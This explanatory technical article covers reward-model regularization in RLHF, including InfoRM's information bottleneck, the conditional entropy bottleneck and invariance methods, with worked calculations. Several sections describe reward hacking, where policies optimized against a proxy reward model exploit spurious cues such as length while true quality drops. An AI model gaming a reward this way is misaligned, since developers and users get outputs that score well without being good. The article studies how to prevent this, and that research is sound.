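# Regularizing reward model representations with information bottlenecks and language-modelling losses

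## What goes wrong in a reward model that these methods try to fix?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Developers train it on preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt in which a person or another AI model has marked the better one. They then use the score in place of human judgment to train a second model, the policy, to write responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

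A reward model's score is only an estimate, and the policy is trained hard to maximize it. The reward model can learn to reward features that merely accompany good answers in its training data (length is the standard example), and the policy will then produce those features in quantity. Many remedies restrain the policy, or train several reward models and combine their scores. Two families of methods instead regularize the internal vector from which a single reward model computes its score. One passes that vector through an information bottleneck, which is a noisy, compressed representation, as in *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The other keeps training the model to predict text from the vector while it learns to score, as in GRM, the "generalizable reward model" introduced in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues,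 2024).

Scalar reward models are still used mainly in preference tuning. There they supply the reward for reinforcement learning or pick the best of several sampled responses (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers now also train against verifiable rewards on tasks with checkable answers, so the learned score matters most for style and other qualities that can't be checked automatically.

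### Turning a language model into a reward model

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the last layer of its backbone computes a vector for each token, called a hidden state. The language-model head then turns each hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To build a reward model, developers keep the backbone and replace the language-model head with a reward head, which maps a hidden state to a single number. The simplest reward head is linear, meaning that it multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight and adds up the products to get the score. This design goes back at least to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) also used it, adding a linear head with random starting weights to a model already fine-tuned to summarize Reddit posts.

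A standard reward model computes its score from the hidden state at the last token, because by then the network has processed the whole prompt and response. It discards the outputs at every earlier token, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out. Everything the score depends on must therefore be encoded in one vector.

The training loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength and sets the probability that a judge picks A over B to A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If the strength is exp(r), where r is the reward model's score, this becomes

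P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training makes the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the model gives the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model assigns the annotator's choice a probability of σ(0.8), or about 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.31 and the loss would rise to 1.17. The gradient with respect to the score difference would also be larger, with a magnitude of 0.69 instead of 0.31. Adding ten to both scores would change none of these values, because the loss depends only on the difference.

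The loss does not encode why the chosen response is better. Its gradient also passes through the head into the backbone and changes the hidden state, at first along directions set by the head's random initial weights. This distortion of pretrained features motivates the work of Yang and colleagues.

### Preference data fit more than one explanation

Suppose annotators label 1,000 pairs of responses without error, and the better response is also the longer one in 900 of them. A scorer that scores by quality matches every label, while one that scores by length alone matches 90% of them.

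Real annotators make mistakes, or at least disagree. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If the annotators in the example pick the better response 75% of the time, regardless of length, then scoring by quality matches 75% of the labels and scoring by length matches 70% (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25), a gap of five points. The lowest Bradley-Terry loss is about 0.56 for scoring by quality and 0.61 for scoring by length, compared with 0.69 for blind guessing.

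With unlimited data and a backbone that could measure quality perfectly, the loss would be lowest for a scorer that used quality alone, because length would add nothing. But length is much easier to detect in a text than quality, and the only evidence against it comes from the 100 pairs where the shorter answer is better, a quarter of which are mislabeled. A scorer that uses both length and quality will therefore fit very well. Length is a spurious cue here, because it correlates with the labels without being what people value. Miao and colleagues call the resulting failure "reward misgeneralization", and they argue that the same feedback can be interpreted in several ways even when training data are ample.

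Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model favored longer summaries. They had labelers make small edits that improved summaries, then checked whether the model scored the edited version higher. Their model with 6.7 billion parameters did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of human evaluators. When the improving edits made the summary shorter, however, the model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for humans, a gap that the overall accuracy barely reveals. The bias appeared even though the researchers had tried to limit the influence of length by restricting their dataset to posts with reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens.

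### KL divergence and mutual information

Two quantities from information theory are needed to go further. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another: draw outcomes from the first, and average the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. Suppose a policy writes a long answer half the time before training and nine times in ten afterwards. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one, looking only at this choice, is

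0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats.

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, and one bit is 0.69 nats. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. The divergence depends on the order of the distributions, and measuring the old policy from the new one gives 0.51 nats.

Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It equals the KL divergence between the two variables' joint distribution and the one they would have if they were independent. If the responses in each of the 1,000 pairs are in random order, someone who hasn't seen them has a 50% chance of guessing the label, which is one bit of uncertainty. Someone who learns which response is longer can guess with 70% accuracy, which leaves 0.88 bits, so the mutual information between length and label is 0.12 bits. For quality and label, it is 0.19 bits. Length, the spurious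 cue, therefore provides more than half as much information about the label as quality does.

### Why optimizing a policy exposes the error

A reward model that scores responses by length can still look accurate on new pairs from the same source as its training data. Policy optimization changes that source by favoring responses with high scores. A response can score high because it is good or because it has a lot of some feature, such as length, that the model wrongly rewards.

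The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n sampling: draw n responses from the policy and keep the one the reward model scores highest. No weights change, but the selected responses follow a new distribution, and its distance from the original one has an exact formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula follows from ranking every possible response by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The original policy draws ranks uniformly, while the best of n draws rank u with density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average log of that density over best-of-n responses. This equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, where that average is −1/n. If no scores tie, the result is the same for any reward model. The divergence grows slowly with n, from 0.64 nats at 4 samples to 5.9 at 1,000 and about 10 at 60,000.

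PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy's weights in small steps to raise the expected reward. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score, so that the policy maximizes

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)],

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy under training, π₀ the model it started from, and β the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log ratio is the KL divergence from the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the term: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps responses close to the sort the reward model saw in training.

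Checking whether the policy really improves requires judging its responses independently of the reward model, and human labels are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead simulated human preferences with a fixed 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers held out a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

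As the proxy score kept rising, the gold score rose at first, then peaked and fell. This is called reward hacking, or overoptimization. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed d(a − b·d) under best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) under PPO, where the constants a and b depended on the proxy. The team chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000 and found that it still held, so it predicted results it had not been chosen to fit. PPO reached a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same progress, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

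Noise alone can explain a gap between the proxy and gold scores. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of every point gained on the proxy would be real and half would be noise, but the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to responses leaving the range in which the proxy's cues tracked quality. Their example is length, since longer answers may be better throughout the training data but stop being better beyond it. Length may also share a cause with quality, such as how informative an answer is, in which case padding adds nothing at any length. This is the researchers' interpretation of the curves, which they did not test by looking inside the reward models, but it motivates changing what the hidden state contains.

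The KL penalty was a weak fix in their runs. For a given KL distance, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. They warned that this finding might be sensitive to training settings.

The simulation's results may not fully carry over to people. The gold model is itself a reward model and may miss some of the same flaws as the proxy, and the setup leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people actually want. Still, Stiennon and colleagues found the same basic pattern when they had human labelers compare summaries from policies optimized to different degrees. Light optimization improved the summaries, further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preference.

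More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192. They raised the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. The peak gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. Under either fit, each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the amount of data. This leaves a good deal of room for methods that get a more reliable score from the same comparisons.

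### Accuracy on unfamiliar pairs is not resistance to hacking

Researchers can show two different results for a reward model. One is that it picks the preferred response more often on out-of-distribution pairs, whose prompts or responses differ from the training data. The other is that a policy can be optimized further against it before true quality drops.

An accuracy test counts each pair in a fixed set once. Optimization instead uses responses from the policy and favors those with the highest scores, including scores that are wrong. For example, a reward model might work well except on one odd kind of response, which the policy writes once in a thousand draws and which gets an absurdly high score. On pairs drawn from that policy, the flaw lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, but best-of-1,000 sampling selects such a response 63% of the time.

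A reward model's accuracy on unfamiliar data and its robustness to optimization may still be correlated. Gao and colleagues guessed that reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, and found what they called weak evidence for this, though their validation pairs came from the same source as the training data. Yang and colleagues tested the two properties separately, first measuring GRM's accuracy on unfamiliar preference sets, then optimizing policies against it and scoring them with a gold model. Miao and colleagues judged InfoRM mainly by the policies trained with it.

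## How does an information-bottleneck reward head work?

An ordinary reward head can use anything in the hidden state. InfoRM puts a short, noisy latent vector between the hidden state and the score, and adds a penalty to the training loss for how much information that vector carries about the response. Encoding a detail therefore raises the loss unless the detail improves label prediction enough to offset the penalty.

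### The original information bottleneck

The idea comes from data compression. A compressor has to discard some detail, and the classical theory leaves it to the engineer to decide which details matter. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) proposed choosing a second variable and defining the relevant information in a signal as the information it provides about that variable. One of their examples is recorded speech. A transcript takes far fewer bits than the sound wave and loses nothing relevant if only the words matter, but it is the wrong summary for identifying the speaker.

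Write X for the signal, Y for the second variable, S for the compressed code, and I(A;B) for the mutual information between A and B. The method chooses the code that minimizes

I(S;X) − β I(S;Y),

where β sets how much a unit of relevant information is worth. At β = 0 every signal gets the same code, and as β grows the code becomes arbitrarily detailed. Tishby and colleagues showed that the best code assigns signal x to codeword s with a probability proportional to

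p(s) × exp(−β KL[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|s)]).

The KL divergence measures how much the distribution of Y given the codeword differs from the distribution of Y given x. The bottleneck therefore treats two signals the same way if they imply the same distribution of Y, however different they look.

This makes the method attractive for reward modelling. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, length has no effect on the odds of either label once the quality ordering is known, so an ideal code would drop it. But the calculation needs the true joint distribution of signals and labels. Tishby and colleagues assumed this distribution was given, but nobody has it for responses and human preferences.

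### A version that neural networks can learn

Mutual information is hard to compute outside a few special cases, such as small discrete alphabets. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced the exact quantities with bounds that a neural network can optimize by ordinary gradient descent. They also moved β to the other term, so that training maximizes

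I(S;Y) − β I(S;X),

and a larger β now means more compression. InfoRM follows this convention. The derivation assumes that the code depends on the label only through the input. A reward model satisfies this, because it reads the response and never sees the label when it computes a score.

Alemi and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. A plain network misclassified 1.38% of the test images, and one with a 256-entry bottleneck and β = 0.001 misclassified 1.13%. The error rose sharply once β passed about 0.01, where the code held less than the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart. When β was close to zero, the network learned to shrink its noise to almost nothing and overfitted. They also found the bottleneck classifiers harder to fool with tiny adversarial changes to an image. They suspected this was because each image maps to a spread of codes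 rather than a single point, which makes a small change less likely to pass through the bottleneck.

### The objective InfoRM starts from

In InfoRM, X is a pair of responses to the same prompt, Y is the label that marks the preferred one, and S is the latent representation. Miao and colleagues state their objective as maximizing

I(S;Y) − β I(X;S|Y).

The second term is a conditional mutual information, which measures how much the latent representation reveals about the responses once the label is known. Encoding the conversation's topic, for example, would normally increase this term, because knowing which response won reveals little about the topic. The term is a reasonable formal definition of information irrelevant to preference. Ian Fischer had already proposed the same trade-off as the Conditional Entropy Bottleneck, which *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) gives as minimizing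 I(X;S|Y) − γ I(S;Y). Dividing by γ and flipping the sign gives InfoRM's objective, with β = 1/γ.

InfoRM doesn't optimize this objective directly. In the first line of their derivation, Miao and colleagues replace I(X;S|Y) with I(X;S), the total information about the responses. Because S depends on Y only through X, the two quantities are related by

I(X;S) = I(S;Y) + I(X;S|Y).

Mutual information is never negative, so the replacement can only make the penalty larger and the objective smaller. The new objective is therefore a lower bound on the original, and maximizing a lower bound is a legitimate optimization method. But the penalty now applies to all the information in the latent vector, relevant or not, which matters a lot for the claim that InfoRM filters out spurious cues.

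### Two bounds make it trainable

What remains is the objective of Alemi and colleagues, and InfoRM bounds its two terms in the same way.

The information about the label, I(S;Y), is the uncertainty about the label beforehand minus the uncertainty left after seeing the latent representation. Training needs an estimate of what is left, so InfoRM uses a decoder, a small network that predicts the label from the latent representation. The decoder's average log loss can't be lower than the true remaining uncertainty. This gives

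I(S;Y) ≥ H(Y) − average of [−log q(y|s)],

where H(Y) is the initial uncertainty and q(y|s) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the correct label. H(Y) depends only on the data, so training can ignore it. For preference pairs the decoder produces a score for each response and applies the Bradley-Terry formula, which makes the average log loss the same Bradley-Terry loss as before.

In the earlier example, scoring by quality instead of guessing blindly lowers the loss by 0.13 nats (0.19 bits), which is exactly the information that quality provides about the label. Ordinary reward-model training therefore already maximizes the first half of the bottleneck objective, and InfoRM adds the noise and the penalty.

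The total information I(X;S) equals the average over inputs of KL[p(s|x) ‖ p(s)], where p(s|x) is the distribution of latents for one input and p(s) is the distribution pooled over all inputs. The pooled distribution is unknown, so InfoRM replaces it with a fixed reference, r(s), under which the entries of the latent vector are independent standard normal variables. This adds KL[p(s) ‖ r(s)] to the average, which is never negative, so the result is an upper bound on the information. The bound is tight only if the pooled distribution is close to the reference. A model can therefore lower the penalty either by discarding information or by rearranging its latents to fit the reference better.

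Both bounds err in the same direction: the quantity that training maximizes never exceeds the true objective (apart from the constant H(Y)).

### Adding noise and pricing it

For each response, InfoRM's encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each entry of the latent vector. The covariance matrix is diagonal, which means that the noise in one entry is independent of the noise in the others. The latent entry is then

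s = μ + σε,

where ε is a random draw from a standard normal distribution.

Writing the sample this way is called the reparameterization trick. Backpropagation computes how a small change in the encoder's weights would change the loss, but it can't differentiate through a random draw whose distribution depends on those weights. Here the randomness comes from ε, which doesn't depend on the weights. For a given ε, raising μ by 0.1 raises s by 0.1, and raising σ by 0.1 changes s by 0.1 × ε, so backpropagation can compute the gradient as usual. Miao and colleagues use one draw per response to save computation, which still gives a gradient that is correct on average.

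The KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the reference has an exact formula. Each entry costs

(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)/2 nats,

and the costs add up across entries. An entry with μ = 0 and σ = 1 costs nothing. If it has those values for every response, it is pure noise and carries no information. An entry with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 costs (4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39)/2, or about 2.32 nats. Two of those nats pay for moving the mean away from zero, and the other 0.32 pay for making the noise smaller than the reference.

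Once σ is small, each further halving makes an entry more precise but adds about 0.69 nats, or one bit, to the penalty. An entry with no noise would have an infinite penalty. The noise therefore limits the information the vector can carry. Shortening the vector alone would not be enough, because a single real number with unlimited precision can in principle encode a whole text.

### The final loss

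Putting the pieces together, InfoRM minimizes

loss = −log σ(g(s_chosen) − g(s_rejected)) + β (KL_chosen + KL_rejected),

where g is the decoder that turns a latent vector into a score, and the σ in front of the bracket is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry loss, not a standard deviation. The noise is drawn separately for the two responses, which is why their KL costs simply add. With β = 0 and no noise, this reduces to the standard loss with a slightly deeper reward head.

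To see the effect of β, suppose the latent vector has one entry, the labels contain no errors, and the encoder always identifies the better response. The encoder could place the chosen and rejected responses close together with a lot of noise, place them far apart with little noise, or ignore the text. The totals below assume the best possible decoder in each case.

| Encoding of the chosen and rejected response | Bradley-Terry loss | KL of both, in nats | Total at β = 0.1 | Total at β = 0.01 |
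|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means +1 and −1, σ = 1 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Means +2 and −2, σ = 0.5 | about 0 | 4.64 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Means both 0, σ = 1 (text ignored) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

At β = 0.1 the noisy encoding has the lower loss, even though a single draw puts the two responses in the wrong order 8% of the time. At β = 0.01 the precise encoding has the lower loss.

The last row also implies a limit on how much information the encoder can keep. A model that ignores the text gets a loss of 0.69, so at β = 0.1 a useful encoder can keep at most 6.9 nats per pair on average, which is 10 bits for two entire responses. If the labels are right only 75% of the time, the Bradley-Terry loss can improve by at most 0.13, and the limit falls to 1.3 nats unless the model memorizes individual labels. At β = 0.001 both limits are a hundred times higher, and the penalty hardly restricts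 any information that would fit in a preference label.

### From hidden state to score

The architecture is a small change to a standard reward model. The pseudocode from Miao and colleagues has three parts:

- a language-model backbone, which computes the hidden state;
- a single linear layer, which maps the hidden state to twice as many numbers as the latent vector has entries, half of them for the means and half for the noise;
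- a small multilayer network, which maps the sampled latent vector to the score.

The experiments with real human preferences used Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot built on Llama 2, whose hidden state has 4,096 entries. With a latent vector of 128 entries, the linear layer has 256 outputs and about a million weights, compared with 7 billion in the backbone. The layer therefore adds negligible computation to each score, whereas an ensemble has to run several reward models.

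The gradient of the KL penalty also flows back through the linear layer into the backbone, so training can change the hidden state. But the penalty applies only to the latent vector, so the hidden state can retain information that the linear layer discards without penalty.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) kept the same objective and loss and applied them to four backbones of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. It also added ways to use the latent space to detect and penalize unusual responses during policy training.

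### Choosing the latent size and β

InfoRM adds two settings to the usual ones, the size of the latent vector and β. In their 2024 experiments, Miao and colleagues tried latent vectors of 32, 64 and 128 entries and β values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. They trained each reward model for one pass over the preference data to limit overfitting.

To compare settings, they trained policies against the resulting reward models and had GPT-4 judge each policy's responses against those of the same model before reinforcement learning. The prompts came from Anthropic-Harmless, a preference dataset about avoiding harmful answers. They excluded ties when calculating win rates. The best results came with 128 entries and β = 0.1.

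Both values, the longest vector and the strongest penalty, are at the edge of the range searched, so the true optimum could lie outside it. But label noise limits how far β can usefully rise above 0.1. In the running example, where labels follow quality 75% of the time, a latent vector's information about the label is at most a quarter of its information about the responses. (The factor is (2 × 0.75 − 1)², a standard result for labels flipped at random.) For any β above 0.25, each nat in the latent vector would therefore add more to the penalty than it could remove from the prediction loss, and the best solution would be to encode nothing. Real preference data mix easy pairs with hard ones, so they will have a different threshold, but there will still be one.

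A good β for one task doesn't transfer directly to another. On MNIST, β = 0.1 was far too strong for the 256-entry bottleneck, but identifying one of ten digits takes more information than choosing between two responses. The effect of β also depends on the implementation. The published formula sums the KL penalty over the entries of the latent vector, so averaging it over 128 entries instead would make the same β 128 times weaker.

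The search also relied on only one dataset, Anthropic-Harmless, and one AI judge. Miao and colleagues used the same dataset as one of their benchmarks for comparing InfoRM with other reward models. They reported comparisons on other data too, so this overlap doesn't explain away their results, but a developer with a different dataset should expect to tune both settings again.

### Should the score be sampled or not?

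During reward model training, the decoder computes the score from a noisy latent vector. When a policy is later trained against the reward model, a developer could keep sampling noise or pass the mean μ directly to the decoder.

The published descriptions of InfoRM don't make clear whether the reward head adds noise to the latent vector or uses its mean when scoring responses during policy training. Miao and colleagues define the reward as g(μ + σε), which includes the noise term σε. Their pseudocode has a separate function for scoring responses during policy training, but it obtains the latent vector with the same call as the training function and doesn't specify whether that call adds noise. In their 2025 paper, Miao and colleagues write the latent vector of a policy's response as a function of the text alone, with no noise term, which hints that scoring uses the mean.

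With sampling, the same response gets a different score each time. In the first row of the table, the best decoder doubles the latent value, so the better response scores 2 on average with a standard deviation of 2. Best-of-n sampling would then partly select responses whose scores were high by chance. The noise would affect PPO less, because PPO averages over many responses, but it would still slow learning.

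Scoring a sampled latent value and scoring the mean can also reward different things. With a linear decoder, the average sampled score would equal the score of the mean, but InfoRM's decoder is a multilayer network, so the two generally differ. For example, if a decoder returns the latent value when it is positive and zero otherwise, then at μ = 0 and σ = 1 the score of the mean is 0, while the average sampled score is 0.40. A policy trained on sampled scores could then raise its average reward by producing responses with a larger σ, even if μ stayed the same.

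Alemi and colleagues ran a related comparison on MNIST, predicting each digit either from one noisy sample or from the average of 12 predictions. Averaging helped at intermediate values of β, but the benefit disappeared around the values that gave the lowest error. This suggests that noise at scoring time may matter little in a well-tuned model, at least when the test images are fixed and nobody is optimizing them against the classifier.

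The bottleneck can shape what the encoder learns from preference data, but it puts no hard cap on what a policy can later exploit, because the KL penalty limits the information in a noisy sample and not in the mean. Suppose two responses differ only in one latent entry, with means of 0 and 0.1 and σ = 1 for both. This difference adds only 0.005 nats to the penalty, and a single sample would barely help distinguish the responses. But their means are exactly distinguishable, so a reward computed from the mean would favor the same response every time. Sampling wouldn't prevent this for long, since a policy trained on many thousands of scores in effect optimizes their average, which is again a fixed function of the text.

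## Does the bottleneck remove spurious cues, or just information?

Miao and colleagues claim that InfoRM filters out information irrelevant to human preference, and their main example is length. A bottleneck does remove information, but whether it removes length depends on how well length predicts the labels, because the labels are the only evidence of preference in the training loss.

### "Relevant" means predictive of the label

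InfoRM's stated objective penalizes only the information that the label doesn't account for, I(X;S|Y), while the implementation penalizes the total, I(X;S). That substitution looks like the weak point in the argument, but undoing it would change very little. As Fischer (2020) notes in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, the two quantities differ by exactly I(S;Y). Substituting this into the stated objective gives

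I(S;Y) − β I(X;S|Y) = (1 + β) I(S;Y) − β I(X;S).

Dividing this by 1 + β gives an ordinary bottleneck objective with a weight of β/(1 + β) on I(X;S). At β = 0.1, the weight is 0.091 instead of 0.1. The stated and implemented objectives are therefore the same method with slightly different weights.

Under both objectives, a feature counts as relevant to the extent that it predicts the label, whether or not it reflects what people value. Spurious cues by definition predict the label, so they count as relevant too.

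A general result seems to support InfoRM's claim, but only for variables that have roughly zero mutual information with whatever the code has to represent. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025), a paper on neural codes in the brain, states that a code that keeps everything a task needs while storing as little of the input as possible must ignore all such nuisance variables. The color of a digit is a nuisance variable if the colors are random, but length in preference data usually isn't, because it carries information about which response was preferred.

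### A cue that predicts better than quality

Suppose a reward model can detect two features of each response pair. One is a cue, such as which response has more bullet points, that matches the label 80% of the time. The other is a quality signal that matches the label 75% of the time, perhaps because the annotators were skimming. Given the label, the two features err independently.

The label starts with one bit of uncertainty. Knowing the cue reduces this to 0.722 bits and knowing the quality signal reduces it to 0.811, so the cue carries 0.278 bits about the label and quality carries 0.189. An exact copy of either feature takes one bit to store. InfoRM's measure of irrelevance, I(X;S|Y), is that one bit minus the information the feature carries about the label, which gives 0.722 bits for the cue and 0.811 for quality. By this measure, quality is less relevant than the cue.

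Each code in the table stores an exact copy of one feature, both or neither. The last three columns give I(S;Y) − β I(X;S), which training is meant to maximize.

| Stored features | Bits about the label | Bits stored | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quality | 0.189 | 1 | 0.179 | 0.089 | −0.011 |
| Cue | 0.278 | 1 | 0.268 | 0.178 | 0.078 |
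| Both | 0.401 | 1.934 | 0.382 | 0.207 | 0.014 |

Under weak compression, the best code stores both quality and the cue. Tightening this bottleneck removes quality first, so from β ≈ 0.13 to 0.28 the best code stores only the cue, and above that it stores nothing. Storing only quality is never best, because quality takes as much space as the cue and is less predictive.

Real latent vectors can also hold noisy mixtures of features, but the ideal bottleneck code depends on a response pair only through the odds of the label. It therefore weights each feature by its log odds, which are ln 4 = 1.39 for the cue and ln 3 = 1.10 for quality. When the two disagree, the odds are 4 to 3 in favor of the cue. An unregularized reward model that fits the data perfectly would also favor the cue, so the bottleneck neither creates this problem nor fixes it. On new responses where the cue has nothing to do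 with preference, both models would be right half the time, while a model that used only quality would be right 75% of the time.

InfoRM's information limit is also too high to force out a useful cue. The limit is (ln 2)/β nats per pair, and recording which response is longer takes 0.69 nats, so there is room for ten such facts at β = 0.1 and a thousand at β = 0.001. With the noisier labels of the example above, the two features together can lower the loss by at most 0.278 nats, which reduces the limit at β = 0.1 to 2.8 nats, or about four bits. Storing both features still takes less than half of that.

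### When compression should help

The earlier example of 1,000 pairs with 25% label noise is more favorable to the bottleneck, because length adds no information about the label once the quality ordering is known. Storing length as well takes another 0.47 bits, which worsens the objective at any positive β.

*What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* (2026) proves a general version of this. It assumes that some feature of the input is sufficient for the label, meaning that the rest of the input adds no further information about the label. Any code for the whole input can then be replaced by one computed from that feature alone, which predicts the label just as well and stores no more information.

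However, the backbone must be able to recognize quality. Suppose it identifies the better response only 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to length. Its judgment then matches 65% of the labels (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25), while length still matches 70%. The judgment carries 0.066 bits about the label and length carries 0.119, so length is again the better predictor. The bottleneck penalizes only the information in the latent vector, so a judgment of quality incurs the same one-bit penalty whether it is easy or hard to compute.

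The proof extends to features that are only nearly sufficient, but the guarantee weakens quickly. If a feature misses a small amount ε of label information, the bound on what the code loses is proportional to √ε × log(1/ε), which is much larger than ε.

Compression should also help against accidental patterns in a finite dataset. Suppose a rare phrase appears in one response in each of three pairs out of 1,000, and all three of those responses won. With random labels, the three responses would all win or all lose a quarter of the time. Storing which response has the phrase, if either does, takes about 0.0325 bits per pair and provides 0.003 bits about the label. At β = 0.1 the penalty is slightly larger than the benefit, so the best code drops the phrase, but at β = 0.01 the best code keeps it.

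The protection against memorization is less complete in theory. A large enough encoder could memorize the winner of every training pair in its weights and pass only that result through the bottleneck. This takes one bit, the same as a prediction made without memorization. In practice, compression does seem to make memorizing harder. Fischer reports that image classifiers trained toward his compression target failed to learn random labels, which ordinary networks can memorize. InfoRM's reward models also train on each preference pair only once, which gives them less opportunity to memorize.

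Miao and colleagues took their simulated labels from a gold reward model and, in one version, flipped a quarter of them at random. The gold score is therefore sufficient for the label by construction, and the only uncertainty is how well the proxy can compute it. Human annotators may respond to length itself, in which case sufficiency is not guaranteed and the simulations show less about how the bottleneck would behave on human labels.

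### Penalizing the conditional term directly

Fischer's method, the Conditional Entropy Bottleneck, avoids replacing I(X;S|Y) with the total. Instead of InfoRM's single fixed reference distribution, Fischer learns a separate reference for each label, which he calls a backward encoder, and penalizes the average of

log e(s|x) − log b(s|y),

where e is the encoder's distribution and b is the reference for the label. This is an upper bound on I(X;S|Y). *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) identifies this label-dependent reference as the difference from the usual variational bottleneck.

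In a reward model, the method could use one reference for chosen responses and another for rejected ones. In the earlier table, an encoding with means of +2 and −2 and σ = 0.5 had a penalty of 4.64 nats under InfoRM. With two references that matched those means and that spread, the penalty would be zero. Training could then separate good responses from bad ones without a penalty for the separation, and the penalty would apply only to differences among responses with the same label.

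The conditional penalty also has a meaningful zero, because it estimates how much information the code holds beyond Fischer's target. That target is a code with I(X;S) = I(S;Y) = I(X;Y), which holds all the information needed to predict the label and nothing more. A code can reach the target exactly only when the input determines the label, which isn't true of noisy preferences.

None of this singles out spurious cues. Storing a cue that always matched the label would add nothing to the conditional penalty. Fischer argues that a code at the target would weight features by their importance for predicting the label, so an attacker would have to change a fragile feature much more to fool the classifier. He treats this as a hypothesis to test by experiment. This defense is more promising for images than for reward models, because an attack on an image classifier usually has to keep its changes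 too small to notice, while a policy can write an answer five times as long.

The original information bottleneck objective optimizes only for features that are concise and relevant for prediction, so *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* (2019) adds an explicit term for robustness.

### Invariance needs more than one source of data

A different approach, based on the invariance principle, looks for features whose relationship to the label stays the same across several datasets, or environments. A classifier may learn to tell cows from camels by the green pasture behind the cows, but the relationship between pasture and the label varies from place to place in a way that the relationship between a cow's shape and the label doesn't.

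In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) worked out when compression adds something to invariance. The invariant features may be fully informative, meaning that once they are fixed, the rest of the input adds nothing about the label, as in the earlier example with perfectly measured quality. Or they may be only partially informative, so that spurious features add information about the label, as in the example with the 80% cue.

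They illustrate the fully informative case with two binary features, a true one that determines the label and a spurious one that usually agrees with it. A linear classifier can use both and still label every training example correctly, as long as the true feature has the larger weight. For example, the weights could be 1 and 0.5, with a positive label for totals above 0.75. An example whose true feature is 0 and whose spurious feature is 1 then scores 0.5 and is correctly labelled negative. If the spurious feature rises to 5, the score is 2.5 and the label is wrong. The situation is similar when a reward model scores answers longer than any in its training data.

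More training environments don't help here, because the flawed classifier is perfect in all of them, but compression can help. If the features agree 90% of the time, the weighted total takes four different values and carries 1.47 bits, while the true feature alone carries one bit and predicts the label equally well.

When invariant features are only partially informative, a bottleneck without an invariance constraint has no such guarantee. Ahuja and colleagues get a guarantee by combining the two, under conditions on how the data can change. In earlier experiments on colored digits, an invariance method alone gave a 50% improvement over ordinary training when color carried extra information about the label, but no improvement when the digit's shape was fully informative.

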